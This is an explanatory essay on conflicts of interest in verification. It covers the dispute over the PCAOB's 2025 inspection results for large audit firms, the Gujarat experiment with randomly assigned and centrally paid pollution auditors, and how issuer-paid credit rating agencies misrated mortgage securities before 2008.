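The PCAOB later put the 2024 figure for all firms at 38%. Erica Williams, its chair when the rates started to fall, attributed the improvement to the board's pressure on firms whose work had slipped during the pandemic. In a March 2025 release, the PCAOB listed steps it had taken, including guidance for firms, help for smaller ones and regular meetings with the committees of company directors who oversee audits.

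By the time the next set of reports came out, Williams had left and the PCAOB had narrowly survived. In April 2025 a House committee took up a draft bill to abolish it and give its work to the SEC (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026). The House passed the proposal as part of a large budget bill. In June the Senate's parliamentarian found that the proposal broke the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions that aren't mainly about the budget out of such bills, and the Senate dropped the proposal.

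The SEC then changed the PCAOB by other means. Williams was forced out in July, and the SEC later replaced all but one of the board members, cut the budget and required substantial staff reductions. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and its penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Penalties had been unusually high under Williams. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity* calculated that her three and a half years accounted for 76% of all the penalties the PCAOB had imposed on auditors since its founding.

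### The dispute over the 2025 results

On 13 August 2026, the PCAOB published its reports on the six largest firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for each firm.

| Firm | 2024: deficient audits | 2025: deficient audits |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
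| KPMG | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The Big Four had 50 deficient audits in 2024 and 20 in 2025. EY accounts for half of the drop, but the deficiency rate at the other three firms also fell, from about 17% to 9%.

George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, argued in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that the inspector had probably become more lenient. Kramer extended the trend of previous years and got an expected rate of 14% to 17% for 2025, depending on the starting year. The actual rate was 8%, a difference of roughly 16 to 24 audits out of 256. Kramer also calculated that chance would produce a fall like EY's only about once in 6,000 times. The exact odds mean little,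 because the calculation treats audits picked mostly for risk as random draws, but the fall is too large to be luck, and hardly anyone claims it was.

The trend is the weaker part of the argument because it rests on two or three data points, all from the years when rates were at their worst. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, and a return to 8% from that level looks much less surprising than a drop from 26%.

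The dates on the reports also made Kramer suspect that one or more firms had got findings removed. A year earlier, all four reports had carried the same date, but now Deloitte's and KPMG's were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. A firm has 30 days to dispute a draft report, and the board can then make any changes it chooses. The firm can then ask the SEC to review the final version before publication. Kramer thought the board more likely than the SEC to have removed findings, because the PCAOB normally publishes a version with the disputed passages blacked out when a firm appeals to the SEC, and no such version appeared for the Big Four. The PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant, who can rule on such appeals, had all worked at EY. Kramer asked whether they had stayed out of decisions about EY, but did not claim to know.

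Two weeks before the reports came out, the law firm King & Spalding told its accounting-firm clients in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (2026) that there had "never been a better time" to contest findings. The note cited a report on Mancera, EY's Mexican affiliate, in which a passage blacked out pending an SEC review now seemed to be permanently blacked out. It also advised firms to ask the SEC to have all traces of such deletions removed, so that nobody would know a finding had existed. If the SEC agreed, a report without blacked-out passages would no longer be evidence that the firm had not appealed.

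None of this shows that anyone removed a finding from a Big Four report, and Kramer conceded that the theory piles one speculation on another. The strongest evidence against it is a forecast EY made four months before the SEC named the new board. Bloomberg Government's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reported that on 1 October 2025 EY announced that it expected a deficiency rate below 10%, which means at most six of the 64 audits inspected. EY's count of deficient audits eventually fell by 15, and the forecast already implied a fall of at least 12. In September, George Botic, then the acting chair and previously the head of inspections, had told Ho that the PCAOB could "say with certainty" that it expected rates to come down again.

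Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* went further and dismissed the suspicion because the new members arrived after the 2025 inspections. But the new board approved the reports and could have trimmed them, though EY's forecast suggests it can't have trimmed much in EY's case. The inspectors may also have been more lenient during the inspections. The PCAOB was under threat of abolition for part of 2025 and its chair was then forced out, so inspectors might have let borderline cases go without being told to. The forecast can't rule this out, because EY would have based it on what the inspectors were telling the firm.

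EY attributed its 2025 inspection result directly to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026). The timing makes this hard to accept in full. EY announced the plan only in 2024, to run through 2027, and the 2025 inspections mostly covered audits of accounts for 2024, when much of the money was presumably still unspent. Part of the money was also for tax software and higher pay for junior staff. Other changes had started sooner, such as central teams to support auditors and more standardised methods.

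The Wall Street Journal's *EY's AuditClean Up* (2025) reported that EY also lost a net 101 public companies as clients between January 2023 and June 2025, while the other three firms all gained. An EY executive described this as a deliberate decision to improve audit quality. If those clients were the hardest to audit, EY's rate could have fallen without any of its remaining audits getting better. Investors in the departed companies would have benefited only if the next auditor did the work better.

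The results for other firms are also inconclusive. Jha reported that the rate for smaller American firms with annual inspections fell from 52% to 18%, a bigger drop than the Big Four's. A board that wanted to please the largest firms had no obvious reason to go easy on smaller ones too. More lenient inspections of all firms might explain both drops, but they should also have lowered the rate at foreign members of the large networks, which rose from 24% to 26%. The PCAOB inspects most of those foreign firms only every three years, however, so the two rates partly cover different firms.

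Better work and fewer difficult clients probably explain more of EY's improvement than edits made in 2026 do. It is unclear how much leniency during the inspections contributed, and the PCAOB hasn't said. Its staff published an overview of the 2025 inspections in October 2026, but Logothetis said that the PCAOB was still working to identify what had produced the results.

The evidence that would settle the question exists, but most of it is confidential. Comparing the draft reports with the published ones would show whether findings had disappeared, and the firms' letters to the board would show why. Kramer pointed out that firms are free to share this material with the audit committees of the companies they audit, and that Congress could probably demand it. These documents would not reveal leniency that began before the drafts were written. To detect that, the PCAOB could have a fresh team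 grade audit files from 2024 and 2025 by one standard, with the dates and original findings hidden. If the team found the 2025 audits no better than the 2024 ones, that would mean the inspectors had changed rather than the audits. Restatements will eventually provide a test that neither the firms nor the PCAOB fully controls, but they are so rare that this may take many years.

### Plans for a different kind of inspection

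Logothetis wants inspectors to focus more on whether a firm's whole system of quality control works and less on faults in single audits. There is a good argument for this, because a fault that recurs across audits usually comes from how the firm trains, staffs or supervises its teams. But accounting firms also assessed systems when they reviewed one another, and Arthur Andersen passed its review. Criticisms of quality controls are also the findings that the law keeps secret for at least a year, so the public may learn less unless the PCAOB changes how it reports.

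Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported that the chair also wants inspectors to draw on each firm's own assessment of which clients and accounts are risky. A firm knows its clients better than any inspector does, so its assessment could help inspectors find the real risks. It would also give the firm some influence over where inspectors look, and they would be least likely to look where the firm had missed a risk. Logothetis has said that inspectors may examine more audits than before, which would partly offset these problems.

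Other recent changes have been mixed. In August 2026 the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it created five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*). The 2026 inspections, the first mainly under the new board, are nearly finished, and PwC forecasts in *Our focus on audit quality* that its number of deficiencies will fall again.

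## The Gujarat experiment with randomly assigned auditors

The PCAOB inspects American auditors, but companies still choose and pay their own auditor. Three former SEC chairmen testified that companies should at least have to change auditors regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did not require even that. A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat went much further and stopped a randomly selected half of a group of factories from choosing or paying their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared the auditors' reports with the pollution actually coming out of the factories' chimneys and drains.

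### Cheap audits that nobody trusted

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996, because government inspections seemed unable to control industrial pollution. Plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a private audit firm every year. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of air and wastewater, and sent its report to the plant and to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that submitted no report risked losing its water and electricity.

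The scheme had safeguards on paper. Team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering, and teams had to renew their certificates every two years. The regulator could decertify a firm for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, so Gujarat already had the kind of rotation the former SEC chairmen wanted.

Despite this, the regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them, and lost. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the trial, cost about 40,000. An auditor charging the average price was probably not taking all the samples.

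### How the trial worked

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. New rules applied to 233 of them in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, whatever they reported. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these backchecks would happen but not where or when. In the second year, the more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

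The new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average, but the researchers estimated that an auditor who had been inventing readings would spend about 26,000 rupees more on each audit after starting to take them.

The colleges were also certified auditors for an even more polluting class of plants, which hired and paid them in the usual way. But the colleges could never compete for the plants in the trial, the auditors had no say in choosing the colleges, and the colleges took their own samples instead of reading the auditors' files.

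Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges take readings at some of the ordinary plants, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers independent readings from both groups of plants.

### Readings just below the limit

The clearest results concern particulates, the fine dust and droplets in smoke, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At ordinary plants, auditors reported that 93% of readings were within the limit, and most of those were in a narrow band just below it.

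| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

The colleges' readings were widely spread, and 59% were over the limit. They would have bunched in the same place as the auditors' readings if the bunching had an innocent cause, such as plants spending just enough on filters to stay legal, or the government setting the limit at a level that most plants could just meet. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, presumably because auditors who made up readings had no reason to make them especially low.

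Across all pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings at ordinary plants were within the legal limit, compared with nearly 85% of the auditors' readings. This is a difference of 29 percentage points, so auditors hid roughly two-thirds of the violations. Under the new rules the difference fell by some 80%, to about 5 points, and auditors hid about one violation in seven. The remaining bunching in the table shows that they were still not fully honest.

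### The same firms under both sets of rules

The same audit firms reported compliance less often under the new rules than under the old ones, so the result is not explained by more honest or skilful firms volunteering for the new scheme. Nine firms worked under both sets of rules at once in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that, within each firm, readings at plants under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than readings at ordinary plants. The difference across all firms was 15 points.

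These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution and did so when it was in their interest, so more training would not have helped much. Even if a firm sent its more careful teams to the plants where a college might check the readings, it had those teams all along and was keeping them away from the ordinary plants. Duflo and colleagues also compared the same firms' readings with the backchecks, which covered far fewer readings. The estimate again favoured the new rules but was too imprecise to rule out chance.

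The trial tested a remedy for conflicts of interest, but it could not have detected an error shared by the auditors and the colleges, because both used the same equipment and procedures. If the standard method had understated some pollutant, both sets of readings would have been too low by the same amount, and the auditors would still have earned their bonus.

### Cleaner plants, mostly the dirtiest ones

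About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the four economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate also depends on extremely high readings from a few plants under the old rules. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues argued that the extreme readings were real because those plants had long records of violations.

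The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The plants that cut their pollution had been far over the limit, and most stayed over it. The regulator's habits explain this well, because only the worst polluters had much to fear from a truthful report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in more than 70% of cases where readings were over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where they were less than one and a half times the limit.

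Better auditing also did nothing about plants that avoided audits. Roughly three in ten plants in each group submitted no report in a given year. Some had closed or were exempt, but the researchers' data suggested that especially dirty plants were among those that didn't submit.

The researchers also tested a more obvious remedy, sending more government inspectors. They hired recently retired staff of the regulator and doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants from about two a year to four. In preliminary results from a companion report, Duflo and colleagues found that the extra visits led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. The estimates are too imprecise to show that honest auditors reduce pollution more than extra inspectors do. The inspections may have reduced pollution by about 0.1 standard deviations, and the estimate for the audits could easily be off by as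 much.

### Which part of the package worked

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think that each change would be weak alone. Without backchecks, auditors could keep a higher fee for themselves or share it with the plant. Backchecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win auditors business. And a randomly assigned auditor would still skip the samples if the fee did not cover them.

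The bonus started a year after the other changes, which provides some direct evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants. Random assignment, a flat fee and backchecks with no stated penalty had therefore probably left a good deal of under-reporting in place. This evidence is weaker than the main result because no group in the second year had the other changes without the bonus, and because the researchers also reassigned auditors when the bonus began.

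Backchecks also seem to have had an effect of their own. Late in the trial, the colleges visited ordinary plants, and audit firms whose clients had just been visited began reporting more accurately at ordinary plants. Duflo and colleagues called this evidence tentative.

The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over time. KPMG found out which of its audits the PCAOB would inspect, which suggests that collusion is a real danger for any permanent scheme. The costs look manageable. The researchers put them at about $1,300 per plant, against $7,300 of benefits from cleaner air and water, though the benefits estimate rests on strong assumptions.

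### Where a second measurement is possible

The backchecks worked because a college could measure the same chimney again, independently of the auditor. Day-to-day variation in emissions could not produce a cluster of readings just under the limit, because it would raise readings as often as it lowered them.

Few professions have a check as convenient as the backcheck. PCAOB inspectors see the auditor's file, not the company's books, so the equivalent would be to redo part of the audit. Even then, much of the work consists of estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay what they owe, and a second accountant can only make another estimate, perhaps with the same error. Credit rating agencies, which are paid by the sellers of the bonds they rate, give opinions about repayments that may be decades away, so nobody can check those opinions by taking a measurement a fortnight later.

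Random assignment and central payment don't require a second measurement, so they could be used in more fields than backchecks. They would remove an auditor's reason to please the client, but without a way to find errors, it would be hard to tell whether the work had improved or to reward those who did it well. They are also harder to use where auditors need time to learn the client's business, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggested that financial auditors might need assignments of more than a year.

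### What Gujarat did next

Gujarat adopted most of the package. According to 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and issued a revised scheme in January 2015, with random assignment, a set fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL reports that software has assigned auditors across the state since March 2015, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence who audits whom. Neither account mentions the bonus for accuracy. Both organisations have an interest in showing that the research changed policy, but an official order supports them on random assignment. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces the regulator's announcement that it would allot auditors for 2020–21 "through randomization".

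There is less reason to trust the audits done since then. India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, examined 26 environmental audit reports from 2017 to 2019 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. The chimney readings in the audits did not match those in the regulator's inspection reports or from continuous monitors. Only six audits calculated a plant's total air emissions, and five of those calculations were wrong. The regulator had not raised the missing figures with the auditors.

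The chapter does not test random assignment. It does not compare these audits with older ones or say how large the mismatches were, and it covers refineries and power stations as well as the kind of textile plant that dominated the trial. Still, rechecks ought to catch such discrepancies, and following them up takes staff. The state had abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018. The audit reports are also not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison that exposed the old system.

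A repeat of the trial in Gujarat would now be difficult, because the software covers the whole state and leaves no group under the old rules. In the economists' next experiment there, factories in Surat installed devices that send the regulator live readings of their particulate emissions. Half of 344 such factories, picked at random, joined a market in which they traded permits to pollute. Their emissions fell by 20 to 30% relative to the rest, according to J-PAL. This result is about emissions trading, so it neither confirms nor weakens the one about auditors.

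Other Indian authorities have adopted parts of Gujarat's system. For a middle category of industries, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) decided to pick auditors at random and pay them itself. It also exempted plants that submit an audit from routine inspection. In Gujarat, audits were done in addition to inspections, so a false report could do more harm in Odisha.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules in August 2025. One rule requires random assignment, which is hard to reconcile with another that lets auditors accept work directly from a project's owner. The ministry left fees to later guidelines and did not provide for backchecks, although a new agency will monitor auditors' performance. Ashok Kumar Ghosh, a former chair of Bihar's state pollution board, raised a more basic concern in Mongabay India's *External auditors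 to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). He said auditors can report violations, but the boards have to act on them. In March 2025, nearly half of the state boards' 11,562 posts were vacant.

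## Credit rating agencies and mortgage securities

A credit rating is a forecast of whether a borrower will repay a debt, expressed as a letter grade. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, the three largest agencies, grade bonds on scales that run from AAA through AA, A and BBB down to C or D. Bonds at BBB or better are "investment grade", and traders call the rest junk. *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010) gives the historical expected loss as less than 0.05% for AAA investments and less than 1% for BBB investments. Levin chaired the Senate subcommittee that investigated the agencies after the 2008 financial crisis.

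Bankers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, much as companies choose and pay their auditors. The agencies were not the bankers' colleagues, so this is not strictly a case of a profession certifying its own members. During the housing boom, the agencies also rated securities made out of other securities they had already rated, so an agency's earlier ratings became the evidence for its later ones.

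### Who pays for a rating and who has to use it

Investors originally paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's began charging bond sellers in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. This arrangement, called issuer-pays, creates a conflict of interest, because a seller wants a high grade and can take its business elsewhere. But it also solved a problem with subscriptions. Investors who hadn't paid for a rating could hear about it from someone who had, or infer it from the bond's price. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models competition between investor-paid and issuer-paid agencies. In the model, investor-paid agencies produce more accurate ratings but don't come to dominate the market, partly because other investors benefit for free.

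American regulators made ratings hard to ignore. In 1975 the SEC began to recognise certain agencies officially and used their ratings to set how much capital stockbrokers had to hold. Other authorities wrote ratings into their own rules. By the 2000s a bank's capital requirement depended partly on the ratings of its investments, and some pension funds could not hold anything below investment grade. Investors could decline to buy a AAA bond they distrusted, but they often weren't allowed to buy a bond they trusted if it lacked a good rating. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, notes that by some accounts the three big agencies issued about 98% of all ratings.

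The conflict of interest was tolerable for ordinary corporate bonds because thousands of companies bought ratings, and losing one customer cost an agency little. But mortgage securities came from a few investment banks that kept returning with new deals. Levin reported that the three agencies' combined revenue rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, and that most of the increase came from rating complex securities.

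### How risky loans became AAA bonds

To make a mortgage security, an investment bank pools thousands of home loans and sells claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims are divided into layers, called tranches. Each month's payments go to the top layer until its holders have received what they are owed, then to each lower layer in turn. Losses fall on the bottom layer first, and the top layer loses money only after defaults have wiped out the layers below it, so even a pool of risky loans can support some very safe bonds. In pools of subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records, the AAA layers typically made up at least four-fifths of the total.

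The layers rated around BBB were harder to sell, so the banks pooled them from a hundred or so mortgage securities and divided the new pool into layers of its own. The product was called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, and rating agencies again gave much of it AAA ratings. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis, described CDOs as a new source of demand for the lower-rated layers of mortgage securities.

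To grade a CDO, an agency needed to know how likely each bond in the pool was to default and how correlated the defaults would be. It took the likelihood of default from the bond's existing rating, which the agency had often issued itself, without re-examining the underlying mortgages, and it assumed a value for the correlation.

A small example shows how much the assumed correlation between defaults mattered. Suppose two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and a bank creates a top layer that loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 10% of 10%, or 1%. If the bonds always default together, it is 10%, so the top layer is as risky as either bond. Cases in between follow the formula for two reviewers who miss the same faults. A correlation of 0.25 gives 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.09, or 3.25%.

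The bottom layer loses if either bond defaults. Its risk is 19% if the defaults are independent, 16.75% at a correlation of 0.25 and 10% if the bonds fail together. The risks of the two layers always add up to 20%, so dividing the pool doesn't remove any risk, and the correlation determines how much of it falls on the top layer.

### Why repackaging magnifies the error

The housing market could produce a correlation of 0.25 between bond defaults. Suppose that nine times out of ten house prices hold up and each bond has a 5% chance of default, but one time in ten prices slump and the chance is 55%. The average is still 10%, so an analyst looking at single bonds would have the right number. Now suppose a bank takes four such bonds, makes a top layer from each pair, and repackages the two top layers into a security that loses money only if both of them do. The new security then loses money only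 if all four bonds default.

| Chance of a loss | Defaults independent | Possible housing slump | Bonds always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bond | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Top layer from two bonds | 1% | 3.25% | 10% |
| Repackaged top layer from four bonds | 0.01% | 0.92% | 10% |

An analyst who wrongly assumes independence understates the risk of the ordinary top layer by a factor of about three, and that of the repackaged one by a factor of more than 90. Knowing that the true risk of each ordinary layer is 3.25% wouldn't be enough to correct the estimate for the repackaged layer. If the analyst still treated the two ordinary layers as independent, the answer would be 3.25% of 3.25%, or about 0.1%, and the true risk is almost nine times that.

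Pooling thousands of loans averages out private misfortunes such as illness and divorce but leaves the risks that all the borrowers share, so layers of large pools tend to fail together. In a very large pool of loans from one housing market, a layer might start to take losses when 10% of the loans have defaulted and be wiped out at 15%, assuming for simplicity that each default loses the whole loan. That layer will be untouched in normal times and worthless after a slump. If the chance of a slump is 10%, the layer's chance of failing is also 10%. A CDO that holds 100 such layers, each from a different pool in the same market, looks well diversified. If the layers were independent, the chance of more than 30 failing would be less than one in 100 million. But all 100 fail in the same slump, so the chance is 10%.

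The mistake wouldn't show in the security's track record as long as house prices held up. The four bonds in the table would then all default together only about six times in a million, so the repackaged security would do even better than the analyst forecast.

### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

Many subprime borrowers could keep up their payments only by refinancing before their low initial rate expired, and they could refinance only if house prices rose. Prices peaked in 2006. By January 2007 nearly 10% of subprime loans were delinquent, up 68% from a year earlier, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, and 22 subprime lenders had closed by late February. Traders reacted before the rating agencies did, and the ABX, an index based on the price of insuring subprime bonds against default, fell steeply in February 2007.

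The agencies did not act on a large scale until July. On July 10, Moody's downgraded 399 subprime securities and S&P put 612 on watch, 498 of which it downgraded two days later. In the first week of that month, S&P had issued more than 1,500 new ratings of mortgage securities, nearly as many as in an average month that spring. The subcommittee questioned whether the agencies had hurried these ratings through to collect the fees before the downgrades began. Even after the downgrades, in July and August, the two agencies gave AAA ratings to layers of a $1.6 billion CDO called Delphinus. They had cut those layers to junk by the end of 2008.

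In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) counted 36,346 Moody's-rated tranches that were downgraded in 2007 and 2008. Nearly a third had been rated AAA. The subcommittee later published the share of AAA mortgage securities that had fallen to junk by February 2010.

| Year of issue | Subprime | Option ARM | Prime, fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 11% | 50% | 3% |
| 2005 | 53% | 76% | 39% |
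| 2006 | 93% | 97% | 81% |
| 2007 | 91% | 97% | 92% |

Option ARMs let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. Lenders had decades of experience with fixed-rate prime loans, which went to people with good credit, so the agencies' ignorance of new types of mortgages can't explain the whole failure. The year of issue mattered more than the type of loan, as one would expect if falling house prices were the common cause.

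The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission used a different measure. Moody's gave AAA ratings to $869 billion of mortgage securities in 2006, and 83% of these were later downgraded, according to a hearing statement reproduced in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*. This figure covers one agency and all kinds of mortgage, and it counts any downgrade, whereas the subcommittee's table counts only downgrades to junk.

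Neither measure is a loss rate. A downgrade is a new opinion from an agency that has just been badly wrong and may be overcorrecting. Many top layers of ordinary mortgage securities eventually lost little, while top layers of CDOs often lost everything, which is consistent with the arithmetic of repackaging. For example, about $1.5 billion of layers in a CDO called Vertical received AAA ratings in April 2007 and were worthless the next year.

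After the downgrades, rules and contracts that had steered investors towards highly rated bonds forced many investors to sell, and the market for subprime securities froze. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction".

### Bad models and bad incentives

An agency with no conflict of interest could still have made a serious mistake. House prices had not fallen across the United States since the 1930s, so the data behind the agencies' rating models contained no national slump. *The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a Harvard thesis based on 735 CDOs, traced their poor performance mainly to low-quality mortgages from 2006 and 2007. It attributed the faulty ratings to the agencies' heavy reliance on models with imprecise inputs.

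But the agencies also kept ratings that they had reason to think were wrong. In July 2006 S&P adopted a mortgage model that required a 40% larger cushion against losses for BBB subprime securities. Levin reported that S&P chose not to retest the securities it had already rated, and that Moody's made the same choice after tightening its own model. Retesting would probably have led to downgrades and angry customers. The old grades therefore remained available as inputs for new CDOs. S&P had also revamped its CDO model in the summer of 2005, then held it back for more than a year while staff looked for a way to justify not applying it to existing deals. One analyst complained in an email that the firm could have released another model months earlier if staff had not had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share". (Alt-A loans required little or no proof of income.)

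Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, separated the results of a leading agency's main model from the judgment of the people using it. For 916 CDOs, they compared the size of the AAA layer that the agency approved with the size that the model implied. The agency frequently approved a larger layer. It added the most to the CDOs that did worst under the model, and the CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the most severe downgrades.

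An analyst may properly adjust a model's output to account for something it leaves out, such as the skill of the people managing the CDO. But Griffin and Tang found that such factors could hardly explain the adjustments. The adjustments also predicted worse results, which they should not have done if they were based on real knowledge. The study covers only one agency and can't establish anybody's motives, but it does rule out the idea that analysts merely followed a faulty model. The model was also faulty, so many of these CDOs would have failed even without the adjustments.

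Bond ratings from the 1970s provide cleaner evidence of how payment by issuers affects ratings. For about four years, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during that time. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker issuer credit, where the conflict of interest was greater.

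If S&P had simply decided it had been too strict, it should have raised its other ratings too. But the comparison can't show which agency had been more accurate. An investor in 1975 who saw Moody's and S&P give a bond the same grade might have taken this as confirmation, when the two agencies had only come to share an incentive.

### Whether investors should pay

One possible remedy for lenient ratings is to return to charging investors by subscription. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) examines what happened when the Egan-Jones Rating Company, which charged investors, began to cover a firm that S&P already rated. S&P's ratings of that firm became more responsive to its credit risk, and rating changes carried more information. A competitor that the issuer doesn't pay can embarrass a lenient agency, so S&P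 had a reason to be more careful.

Egan-Jones was not necessarily the better judge, however. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared its corporate bond ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies. S&P was both stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and had similar or lower accuracy. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer sudden large downgrades. The two studies are compatible, because a second opinion can improve the first without being better than it.

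Investors can have a conflict of interest too. If regulations limit a fund or an insurer to highly rated bonds, it may want a generous rating on a risky bond that pays more interest. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields, as one would expect if it was catering to such customers. All these studies concern corporate bonds, and none examined an investor-paid agency's ratings of mortgage securities during the boom.

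### "Like many others"

The agencies' main defence was that hardly anybody saw the housing slump coming. S&P said that, "like many others", it had not foreseen the slump's speed and extent (HousingWire, *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*). Witt (2010), a former managing director at Moody's, said the same of almost every major participant in the capital markets. Weill (2010), who had led the team monitoring Moody's mortgage ratings, said in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* that in early 2007 the firm believed the securities had enough protection.

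Much of this is true. In the summer of 2007 the chairman of the Federal Reserve was still assuring the public that the subprime mortgage trouble would be contained. Several banks that had paid for AAA ratings also kept large amounts of the securities and lost billions on them. They would have tried harder to sell if they had known the ratings were worthless. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that a huge position in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

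But many of these others were calm because they relied on the ratings, so their calm is poor evidence that the agencies' mistake was reasonable. A AAA rating is also supposed to hold up in a slump that nobody predicts, so the agencies only needed to know what would happen to the bonds if house prices fell, not when prices would fall.

Some of the agencies' staff had seen the danger. An S&P employee wrote in August 2006 of "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud" in the mortgage industry. The next month, another employee reported that the head of the firm's surveillance group was seeing losses of nearly half on individual loans. This employee thought the data might be "too much of a powder keg" to publish. A few investors, such as the hedge fund Paulson & Co., bet against subprime mortgages and made billions.

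The agencies' shared failure to account for a housing slump probably explains most of the rating error, since it affected nearly every mortgage security of those years. Their conflict of interest better explains why they gave higher ratings than their own models supported and left old ratings unchanged after finding flaws in the methods behind them.

### What regulators changed

Before the crisis the agencies had little supervision. *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010) puts the SEC's lack of oversight first among the causes of the failure. Raiter ran S&P's residential mortgage ratings until 2005. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American law passed in response to the crisis, created an office within the SEC that must examine every recognised agency each year. But Congress kept a ban on regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so SEC examiners can check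 whether an agency followed its own procedures and managed its conflicts of interest, but they can't order it to assume a higher correlation between defaults.

The European Securities and Markets Authority has supervised rating agencies in the European Union since 2011 and can fine them or withdraw their registration. A later EU law generally bars an agency from rating new repackaged securities backed by the same lender's assets for more than four years. This rotation weakens the tie between an agency and its customer, but it is much less effective against an error that the next agency's model also contains.

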